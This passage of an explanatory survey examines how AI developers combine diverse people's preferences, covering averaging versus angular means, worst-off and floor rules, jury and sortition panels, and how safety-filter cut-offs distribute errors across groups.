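Feffer and colleagues also proved that the majority can always misreport its preferences in a way that makes the average identical to its own true vector. In the 90-degree case, it reports a vector rotated 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. The two groups' components perpendicular to the majority's true vector then cancel, because 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, and the majority wins every dispute.

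The minority can exaggerate too, but it has less weight. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of definite reports that neither group could improve on alone, the majority therefore wins all disputes. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α))

where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is 154.6 degrees for a minority of 30% and 125.1 degrees for one of 45%. At or above the limit, at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

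According to an informal argument in the paper, the groups need not conspire as long as individuals know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Few people who answer dilemmas on a website would know either. The result is more worrying when the answers come from a standing panel or an organised campaign, whose members can watch how the system behaves and adjust their answers.

### What the two-group model leaves out

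Real groups are not uniform, and Feffer and colleagues assumed they were only to make the analysis clear. In their model, people also report their vectors directly, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues had to infer them from choices. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often. If most of the car's dilemmas were about a single feature, a 30% minority could lose nearly all disputes or win far more than its share.

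How much damage averaging does also depends on how far apart people are. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, measured the angles between people's vectors in three datasets. The average angle was 21 degrees in the Moral Machine data, 57 degrees for choices about who should receive a kidney, and 62 degrees for choices about donated food. Under Feffer and colleagues' formula, a 30% minority would win 29.8% of disputes at 21 degrees and 28.2% at 62 degrees, so averaging would do little damage. But Wojtowicz and colleagues, who fitted a vector to each participant's choices, found that people in the Moral Machine data disagree about direction. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead fitted one vector per country, which hides any disagreement within a country. The amount of conflict researchers find therefore depends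 partly on how they estimate it.

Baharav and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary average with the angular mean, the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. With two groups d degrees apart and a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 0.3 × d degrees from the majority, so it sides with the minority in exactly 30% of the comparisons on which the groups disagree, whatever the angle between them. For any number of groups, they proved that the angular mean agrees with each group on a share of all comparisons at least as large as that group's share of the population, again assuming that outcomes vary equally in all directions.

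That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it includes comparisons on which everybody agrees. With an angle of 90 degrees between the groups, a 30% minority with no influence would still agree with half of all decisions. The guarantee also becomes tiny when each person counts as a separate group. The team created more conflict by keeping only the two features in the kidney data that produced the most varied angles between people. The worst-served of the 404 people then agreed with the decision in less than 0.1% of comparisons under the ordinary average and about 0.8% under the angular mean. A method that holds a new vote on each batch, and gives less weight to people who have just got their way, raised this to 19%, but its decisions are harder to explain in advance because they do not follow one fixed set of weights.

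### Other rules on the same case

The table applies several rules to the 30% minority, with all vectors of length 1. The majority loses whatever share of disputes the minority wins.

| Rule | Minority's share at 90° | Minority's share at 150° | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 26% | 12.5% | Units |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% | Nothing in this case |
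| Randomised dictatorship | 30% on average | 30% on average | Nothing |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% | Nothing |
| Average with a floor for each person | 26% | 40% | Units |
| Worst-off group first | 50% | 50% | Levels |
| Average of a panel with half its seats for the minority | 50% | 50% | Units |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. No individual can gain by misreporting, although a group acting together sometimes can. But when 70% of people report the same weight, that weight is the median, and the other 30% have no influence on it. In a more varied population, the result would also depend on the lengths of people's weight vectors.

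Randomised dictatorship draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It uses only each person's preferred option, so it needs no scale, and nobody gains by lying. Feffer and colleagues report the standard objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If the system makes a single draw for all its decisions, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and otherwise wins none. A new draw for each case spreads out the wins, but the system could then treat identical accidents differently.

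Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can usually reproduce the average effect of these draws, because a model that answers with probabilities is already a compromise between people. They also proved that the loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large. If a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, the draw usually picks someone from the majority. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined.

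A worst-off rule makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If satisfaction is the share of all comparisons that go a group's way, the best compromise lies halfway between the two groups' vectors. When the vectors are 90 degrees apart, each group agrees with 75% of all decisions and gets its way in half of the comparisons on which the groups disagree. The result is the same even if one group is a minority of 1%, so the rule can greatly reduce a large majority's satisfaction, and whoever defines the groups has considerable power.

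This rule needs comparable levels of satisfaction. Suppose members of the minority report satisfaction 10 points lower than others would in the same situation. At 90 degrees, the rule would compensate them by raising their share of disputes from 50% to 60%. A constant shift like this would not change which option has the highest average, so averaging needs only comparable units. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, rescale every party's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and say that this involves no loss of generality. The rescaling does lose generality under a worst-off rule, because it gives someone choosing between ruin and safety the same range as someone choosing between two minor inconveniences.

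A floor can protect individuals with fewer assumptions. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody is worse off than if the system had tossed a coin for every decision. The condition compares each person only with their own baseline, so it needs no common scale, although calculating total welfare still does. At 90 degrees, the average already meets the condition. At 150 degrees, the minority would agree with only 27% of decisions under the average. The floor raises the minority's agreement to 50% and lowers the majority's from 90% to 67%.

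### Tests on language models

The worst-off rule was an early candidate for language models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data came from a simulated group that liked positive film reviews and 20% from one that liked concise reviews. The trained model wrote text that was both positive and concise, but this conflict was easy to resolve because the two preferences are compatible.

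*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the experiment with different minority shares. The rule served the minority poorly until the minority supplied about 20% of the data, because the developer cannot learn a group's preferences well from a few comparisons. The paper's alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to learn how that group differs, which improved the win rate by up to 20%.

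Both methods still need reward levels that can be compared across groups. Pairwise comparisons do not fix the zero point of each group's rewards, so the design of the reward model can determine which group counts as worst off.

Proportional influence is also hard to achieve with pairwise data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method can reproduce randomised dictatorship from pooled comparisons alone. For example, in one population, half the people rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, but b is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of half the people in the second.

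Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who could have an answer as their first choice, which is the answer's lowest win rate against any other answer. Their method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on simulated preferences between ten colours. The model beat its starting version in 62% of comparisons, against 86% for a model trained with standard DPO. But the worst-served group's favourite colour appeared at 9% of its proportional rate, which is still low, compared with practically 0% under DPO. On a larger set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating groups that preferred different styles, the rate was still only 50% of proportional, compared with 38% under DPO, with almost no loss in win rate.

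Kim and colleagues state that standard RLHF ignores proportions, while Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that it has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen rater. Both can be right, because they describe different ways of using a reward model. If 51% of people prefer one answer, a system that copies the estimated choice probabilities gives that answer 51% of the time, while a system that always picks the answer with the highest reward gives it every time. The further training pushes a model towards the highest reward, the less influence the other 49% have.

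Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated who would lose under different rules, using the preferences of 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. The welfare-maximising rule, RLHF and randomised dictatorship each left some raters worse off than coin tosses would. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. The team calculated these effects from 15 estimated features of the answers and did not ask raters how satisfied they were. It also inferred strength of preference from choices, so a rater who chose very consistently may have counted as caring more.

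A developer who doesn't specify a rule for combining preferences may leave the choice of rule to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three language models a group's preferences and asked them to choose on the group's behalf. In one experiment, the models' choices matched an additive rule in 55.6%, 26.9% and 60.9% of cases, and a competing rule in the rest. All three models applied either rule without error when told which one to use, so the variation was not due to a lack of ability.

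### Panels with chosen membership

Another approach is to decide openly whose judgements count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment for toxicity. A developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance half women, and the system draws raters to match and combines their predicted scores. The makeup can vary with the subject, for instance with a larger share of religious jurors for a comment about religion.

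Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. This changed 14% of classifications. The system's predictions of an individual juror's score were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. The study therefore shows that jury membership affects classifications and that the system can represent the chosen jurors better than a standard model. It does not show that the changed classifications were more correct, and the jurors never saw the new comments.

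A group's influence on a jury depends on how many seats it has and how the jury combines its judgements. Suppose four of twelve jurors would score a comment's toxicity at 80 out of 100 and the others at 40. The mean is 53, and it rises to 60 if the first group gets six seats. In a majority vote on whether to remove the comment, the four would be outvoted. Gordon and colleagues average scores within each jury, so differences in how people use the scale still affect the result. Giving one group more seats reduces the influence of the others, and the moderator makes the final decision about how to allot them.

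A lottery with quotas limits that discretion. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the method for selecting citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters from PRISM that matched the US population on seven characteristics. They trained one Llama model on the panel's preferences and another on those of all 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 then judged both models' answers against the principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, and the panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons.

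Better representation may not be the main reason. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on all the raters, weighted by their chance of selection. They proved that this gives the same training objective, on average, as drawing a panel, yet the weighted model won only 52.0% of comparisons with the unweighted one. The single panel may have been a lucky draw, or training on a tenth as much data, with each example repeated about ten times as often, may have helped. Reducing the amount of training did not change how the models ranked. Training on random panels of 145, without quotas, would be a better test. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of the study.

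### Procedures that do more than vote

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with an organisation that distributes donated food, gave the people affected a larger part in building the system. Each participant helped create a model of their own beliefs about who should receive a donation. Gordon and colleagues explain that each model casts one vote on every new donation. The system combines the models' rankings with the Borda count, which uses only the order of each person's options, so nobody gains influence from having larger scores.

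This lets people shape a model that represents them instead of having their data pooled with everyone else's, but it does not by itself protect a minority. If 30% of the models disagreed with the rest, they would lose every dispute with only two options. When Baharav and colleagues selected small groups of people with sharply opposed views, the Borda count often gave the worst-served person less than a proportional share of agreement.

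*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure meant to change what people vote on. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what the participant finds important and summarises this on a "values card". Values from the study included helping the girl make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and helping her find people with more life experience.

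Participants then see pairs of values and judge which is wiser in that situation. Their answers form a moral graph, a network in which links lead from one value to another judged wiser, and the highest-ranked values guide the response. A minority can therefore gain influence beyond its numbers if others recognise that it knows something they do not. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated them experts.

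Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% called the final graph fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These results are encouraging for such divisive subjects, but an overall figure can hide a dissatisfied minority. If the remaining 11% all belonged to one group that made up 30% of participants, more than a third of that group would not have called the graph fair. The chatbot's summaries may also have made opposed positions sound more compatible than they are.

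The procedure needs no rating scale, but it depends on people being willing to call someone else's value wiser than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not well suited to conflicts where one side can gain power only if the other loses it. They also left training a model on the moral graph to later work, so the trial measured what people thought of the graph but not how a model trained on it would behave.

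## Cut-offs and their unequal effects on groups

A safety filter needs a cut-off as well as an aggregation rule. The filter passes a text that scores just below the cut-off and blocks one that scores just above it, even if no rater would notice a difference between them.

### How small differences become different treatment

Suppose the harm scores of a set of texts roughly follow a bell curve, with a mean of 40 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A filter with a cut-off of 50 blocks 31% of them. If raters score texts about one group 5 points higher than equally harmful texts about everyone else, the filter blocks 40% of the texts about that group. With a cut-off of 90, the same 5 points raise the share blocked from 0.6% to 1.2%. The bias affects the most texts when many score close to the cut-off, but the relative difference between groups is larger at the high cut-off, where few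 do.

Raters often disagree most about where one label ends and the next begins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that raters labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Of the disagreements between raters, 42.6% were between "hateful" and "offensive", whereas an even spread over the three pairs of labels would give a third. Raters who see a post in much the same way but set different cut-offs between the two labels would produce this pattern. Models that learned each rater's labels separately became less confident about these posts but predicted their labels no more accurately.

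### Errors from a group's standpoint

A text is wrongly allowed from a group's standpoint if most members would block it and the system lets it through. It is wrongly blocked if most members would allow it and the system stops it. The two error rates are

wrongly allowed = share of the texts the group would block that the system allows

wrongly blocked = share of the texts the group would allow that the system blocks

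If 80% of one group and 10% of everyone else object to a text, any decision about it is wrong in somebody's view. Error rates by group show who bears the errors, but not whose view should prevail. That depends on whether the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority.

A group's standpoint has to come from its members. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) had gender-queer raters label the texts on which it tested five language models. But members may not agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge tweets and other texts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against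 women. The sample was tiny, and the texts often gave no clue to who was speaking, so some of the disagreement may come from uncertainty about the speaker. Still, when members split almost evenly, a developer should report the split instead of inventing a group verdict.

### Seats and cut-offs on a panel of five

Suppose a group makes up 15% of raters. Its members object to a certain harmful text with probability 0.8, and everyone else objects with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen rater therefore objects with probability

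0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.205

If five random raters judge the text and the system blocks it after three objections, the chance of blocking is

10 × 0.205³ × 0.795² + 5 × 0.205⁴ × 0.795 + 0.205⁵ = 6%

If two objections are enough, the chance is 27%.

Suppose the developer reserves two of the five seats for the group and fills the other three from everyone else. Both members of the group object 64% of the time. If three objections are needed to block the text, they also need one from the other three people, who rarely object, so the chance of blocking is only 18%. If two objections are enough, the two members can block the text by themselves, and the chance rises to 73%.

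The same filter also applies to the group's own speech, such as a joke that uses a reclaimed slur. Suppose members object to such a joke with probability 0.1 and others with probability 0.5. The table gives the errors from the group's standpoint.

| Panel | Objections needed | Harmful text wrongly allowed | Own speech wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 94% | 39% |
| Random | 2 | 73% | 73% |
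| Two reserved seats | 3 | 82% | 20% |
| Two reserved seats | 2 | 27% | 57% |

On the random panel, lowering the cut-off from three objections to two stops another 21% of the harmful texts but also another 34% of the group's own speech. If both kinds of text are equally common and both errors equally bad, the group is worse off. With reserved seats, the same change stops another 55% of the harmful texts and another 37% of the group's own speech, so under the same assumptions the group gains. Developers therefore have to choose the seats and the cut-off together. If they tested the lower cut-off only on random panels, they would conclude that it hurts the group, and if they tested reserved seats only with the higher cut-off, they would conclude that the seats do little against harmful texts.

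The best combination also depends on what people post. With reserved seats, the lower cut-off stops helping the group once people post more than about 1.5 pieces of the group's own speech for every harmful text. Adding a third reserved seat and requiring three objections would reduce wrongly blocked speech to 8% and wrongly allowed harmful texts to 41%. But it would give the group, which makes up 15% of raters, a majority on every panel, including panels that judge texts about other people. A developer could limit this by varying the number of reserved seats by subject, as jury learning allows.

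### Evidence from content moderation

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) varied both seats and cut-offs using real judgements. These came from a survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether a platform should remove each one. Chen and Lee simulated pools of moderators with different members and removed the comments each pool would have removed. They then calculated the percentage fall in the average toxicity perceived by each group, which they call the group's protection.

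When one randomly chosen moderator decided on each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users were less protected than others until LGB moderators made up about 40% of the pool. When three of five moderators had to agree, that threshold rose to roughly 70%. Under the same majority rule, the threshold for Black users compared with white users was about 60%. The next table gives the gap in protection, in percentage points, when each group supplies 10% or 90% of the moderators. A negative number means the group is less protected.

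| Objections needed | LGB users, 10% of pool | LGB users, 90% | Black users, 10% | Black users, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −13.8 | +18.6 | −11.7 | +20.5 |
| 3 of 5 | −5.9 | +2.9 | −5.7 | +4.8 |
| 4 of 5 | −2.7 | +0.8 | −2.8 | +1.7 |

Who the moderators are matters much more when the cut-off is low. The gaps in the last row are small because participants wanted to remove comments in only 15.4% of their judgements, so a rule that needs four objections removes few comments for any group. Most people in the survey had not rated the same comments, so Chen and Lee used a model to fill in the missing judgements for the rules with five moderators. The model reproduced only 69% to 81% of the differences between groups on the most toxic comments.

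They also conclude that a pool matching the US population still leaves Black and LGB users underprotected. Their measure may exaggerate this, because it divides the drop in a group's average rating by the group's original average. Suppose removing the same comments lowers every group's average by 0.15 points. That is a 16% reduction for a group whose average was 0.95, but only 12% for a group that rates every comment 0.3 points higher. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white participants, and LGB participants rated them almost 0.3 points higher than others. A habit of giving higher ratings could therefore produce a gap of about 4 percentage points, which is much of the gap between LGB users (9% to 11%) and others (14% to 18%). It would not explain why protection changes with who is in the pool, since the habit stays the same.

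Chen and Lee measure only perceived toxicity in the comments that remain, so a filter that removed nearly everything could score very well. Audits of commercial filters also count wrongly blocked texts, but they usually judge errors against a dataset's labels instead of each group's own view. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024, including Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which scores each comment from 0 to 1. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one 83% of the time. But it missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more hateful texts. On a dataset of longer comments with explicit hate, it missed 21% of the hateful texts.

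Changing the cut-off doesn't help if the score fails to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. Another Google service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, and ranked such texts no better than chance. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers for better guidance on setting cut-offs, but a developer first has to check how well the score ranks texts within each group.

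Flag rates alone are weaker evidence of unequal errors. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the safety classifier Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of texts that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people, but the first set could contain more abuse. In a sample of 500 sentences, human raters would have kept 91.3% of the content flagged by this kind of classifier, so many of the flags were probably mistakes. This overall percentage does not show whether mistakes were more common in texts that mention transgender people.

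### Cut-offs for groups and for individuals

If people draw the line in different places, a platform could give each group or person a different cut-off. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Perspective. They looked for the cut-off that best predicted which comments participants did not want to see, first for everybody, then for demographic groups and finally for each person.

The best universal cut-off was right 37% of the time. Setting separate cut-offs by age raised this to 44%, the largest gain for any demographic characteristic. LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, but setting separate cut-offs by LGBTQ+ status left accuracy at 37%. Personal cut-offs were right 68% of the time on average and improved accuracy for 71.5% of participants.

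The rise from 37% to 68% overstates the benefit of personal cut-offs. Kumar and colleagues chose cut-offs by F1, a measure that rewards catching unwanted comments but gives no credit for correctly showing the rest. For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off by F1 was zero, which hides everything. Their figures imply that the universal cut-off hid almost every comment, although participants wanted to hide only about a third. Showing everything would have been right about 66% of the time, nearly as often as the personal cut-offs. They also chose and tested each person's cut-off on the same comments, which inflates the result.

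Newer systems learn several cut-offs per person. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each user a separate cut-off for each of ten qualities, such as insult and violence. A new user's cut-offs start at the population medians, and the system adjusts them as the user flags posts. It was up to 32% more accurate than filters that treat everyone alike.

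The published update rule can wrongly lower cut-offs for qualities the user did not object to. When a user flags a post, the system lowers the cut-off for every quality on which the post scored below that user's current cut-off. If a new user flags a post because of its violence, and the post contains no insult, the cut-off for insults still drops from, say, 0.5 to about 0.35. Posts that the user leaves unflagged can raise that cut-off again, but only if the user sees them.

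A filter can also appear personalised by becoming stricter for everyone. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) tests for this by measuring how much a method reduces each of six kinds of toxicity for each user, subtracting the average change across users, and checking whether the remainder matches that user's own sensitivities. It then repeats the calculation with the users' profiles shuffled. Several methods did poorly on this test even though, overall, they brought toxicity closer to users' preferences.

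Users need to know what a setting does. Participants in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) wondered how a platform defines "extreme toxicity", and two found that an on-off switch left their feed "way too overly positive". Most participants preferred sliders or separate categories. Very strict settings also have a drawback that users may not notice. *Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes* (2024) analysed Reddit communities and found that the vocabulary of discussions changed markedly when users set a Perspective cut-off below about 0.1.

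*Recourse for reclamation* (2024) proposes two cut-offs for chatbots. The system shows everything below the lower cut-off and blocks everything above the higher one. In between, it hides text by default but lets the user permit particular phrases, such as reclaimed slurs. This could reduce wrongly blocked speech without changing what other people see. It does not help with instructions for building a weapon, because those put people other than the reader at risk.

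### How much inequality people accept

Once a developer knows the error rates for each group, someone has to decide how large a difference is tolerable. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, put this question to 30 people without AI expertise. Participants examined a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and chose which characteristics should not lead to unfair treatment, how to measure fairness for each, and how far the result could depart from perfect fairness. The analysis covers 26 participants, because the other four cared about which information the model should use to judge an applicant's ability to repay rather than about differences in its results.

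Participants chose six characteristics on average, including some that the law does not protect, such as whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different characteristics. For foreign workers, the most popular measure was equalised odds, which requires each group to have the same rate of good risks wrongly refused and the same rate of bad risks wrongly approved, judged by the lender's records. Participants who chose it accepted an average departure from equality of 3.2%. For age, the most popular measure was whether changing only an applicant's age would change the decision, with an average limit of 6%. Common practice allows 10% or 20%. Limits for measures that participants designed themselves ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

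These averages come from about five people each, and the comparison with usual practice mixes units. If a lender approves 20% of one group and 16% of another, the gap is 4 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. A 6% limit on decisions that change with age uses a third measure, the share of decisions affected. The strictest limits would also be hard to enforce because the test data had only 200 applicants. If 40 of them belonged to one group and the model approved 70% of that group, the standard error of the approval rate would be about 7 points.

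A small qualitative study can show that people without training can make such choices, what reasons they give, and which concerns are missing from the options experts usually offer. No participant chose demographic parity, for instance, a very common measure that requires equal approval rates regardless of applicants' ability to repay. The study cannot show how common these views are in the population. Most participants were under 30 and had a university degree, and none had to live with the drawbacks of a strict limit, such as a less accurate model.

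A follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), asked 18 people to write their own fairness criteria. Of the 47 criteria they wrote, 18 concerned how the model used information rather than its results. Most limits on the acceptable gap fell between 0% and 20%, so it is less clear than in the earlier study that they were stricter than usual practice. Two participants rejected a single fixed limit because they thought the acceptable gap should depend on circumstances. Eight participants required the model to meet a set number of their criteria, which adds another cut-off.

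The first study suggests three ways to turn such varied choices into one standard. A developer could adopt the most popular measures with the most common limit, let people negotiate, or use an algorithm to search for a model that satisfies as many demands as possible. Luo and colleagues warn that popular choices may reproduce society's biases and that negotiations can deadlock. Using the most common limit would also overlook a small group that needs a stricter one.

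### A check for developers

Before examining any results, a developer can list the normalisations, panels and cut-offs it could reasonably defend, then recompute every decision under each combination. The list should exclude methods whose assumptions clearly fail, such as separate rescaling when raters scored different kinds of items. Ghafouri and colleagues varied only which raters to keep and reported that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped, though this figure is disputed.

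In the example from the discussion of centring, the targeted group scored the harm of four hateful posts at 65, 75, 85 and 95, and everyone else scored it at 25, 35, 45 and 55. Suppose a score above 50 counts as an objection and the system blocks a post if at least 30% of the panel objects. When the scores are centred, the developer adds the panel's overall mean back to them.

| Scores | Group has 15% of seats | Group has 40% of seats |
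|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blocks the fourth post | Blocks all four |
| Centred | Blocks the third and fourth | Blocks the second, third and fourth |

Only the fourth post gets the same decision in every case. The targeted group would block all four posts, and everyone else would block only the fourth. With raw scores and 15% of seats, the system wrongly allows three posts by the group's standards and makes no errors by everyone else's. With raw scores and 40% of seats, it makes no errors by the group's standards and wrongly blocks three posts by everyone else's. The centred versions split the three errors two to one, in one direction or the other, so the choice of method here changes only who bears the errors.

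To count these errors, the developer needs a measure of each group's view that does not depend on the normalisation. The centred scores are identical for both groups, so a developer who judged errors by them would find none for either group. The developer could get a better reference by asking enough members of each group directly whether the system should block the post.

For each combination, the report should give both error rates for every group and the number of texts used to calculate each rate. If a group would block 50 of the test texts and the system allows 20% of those, the standard error is almost 6 points, so a small gap between groups may be due to chance. More rater time should go to decisions that change from one combination to another. If they still change after that, the developer has to choose a combination and say which group's errors it has accepted.
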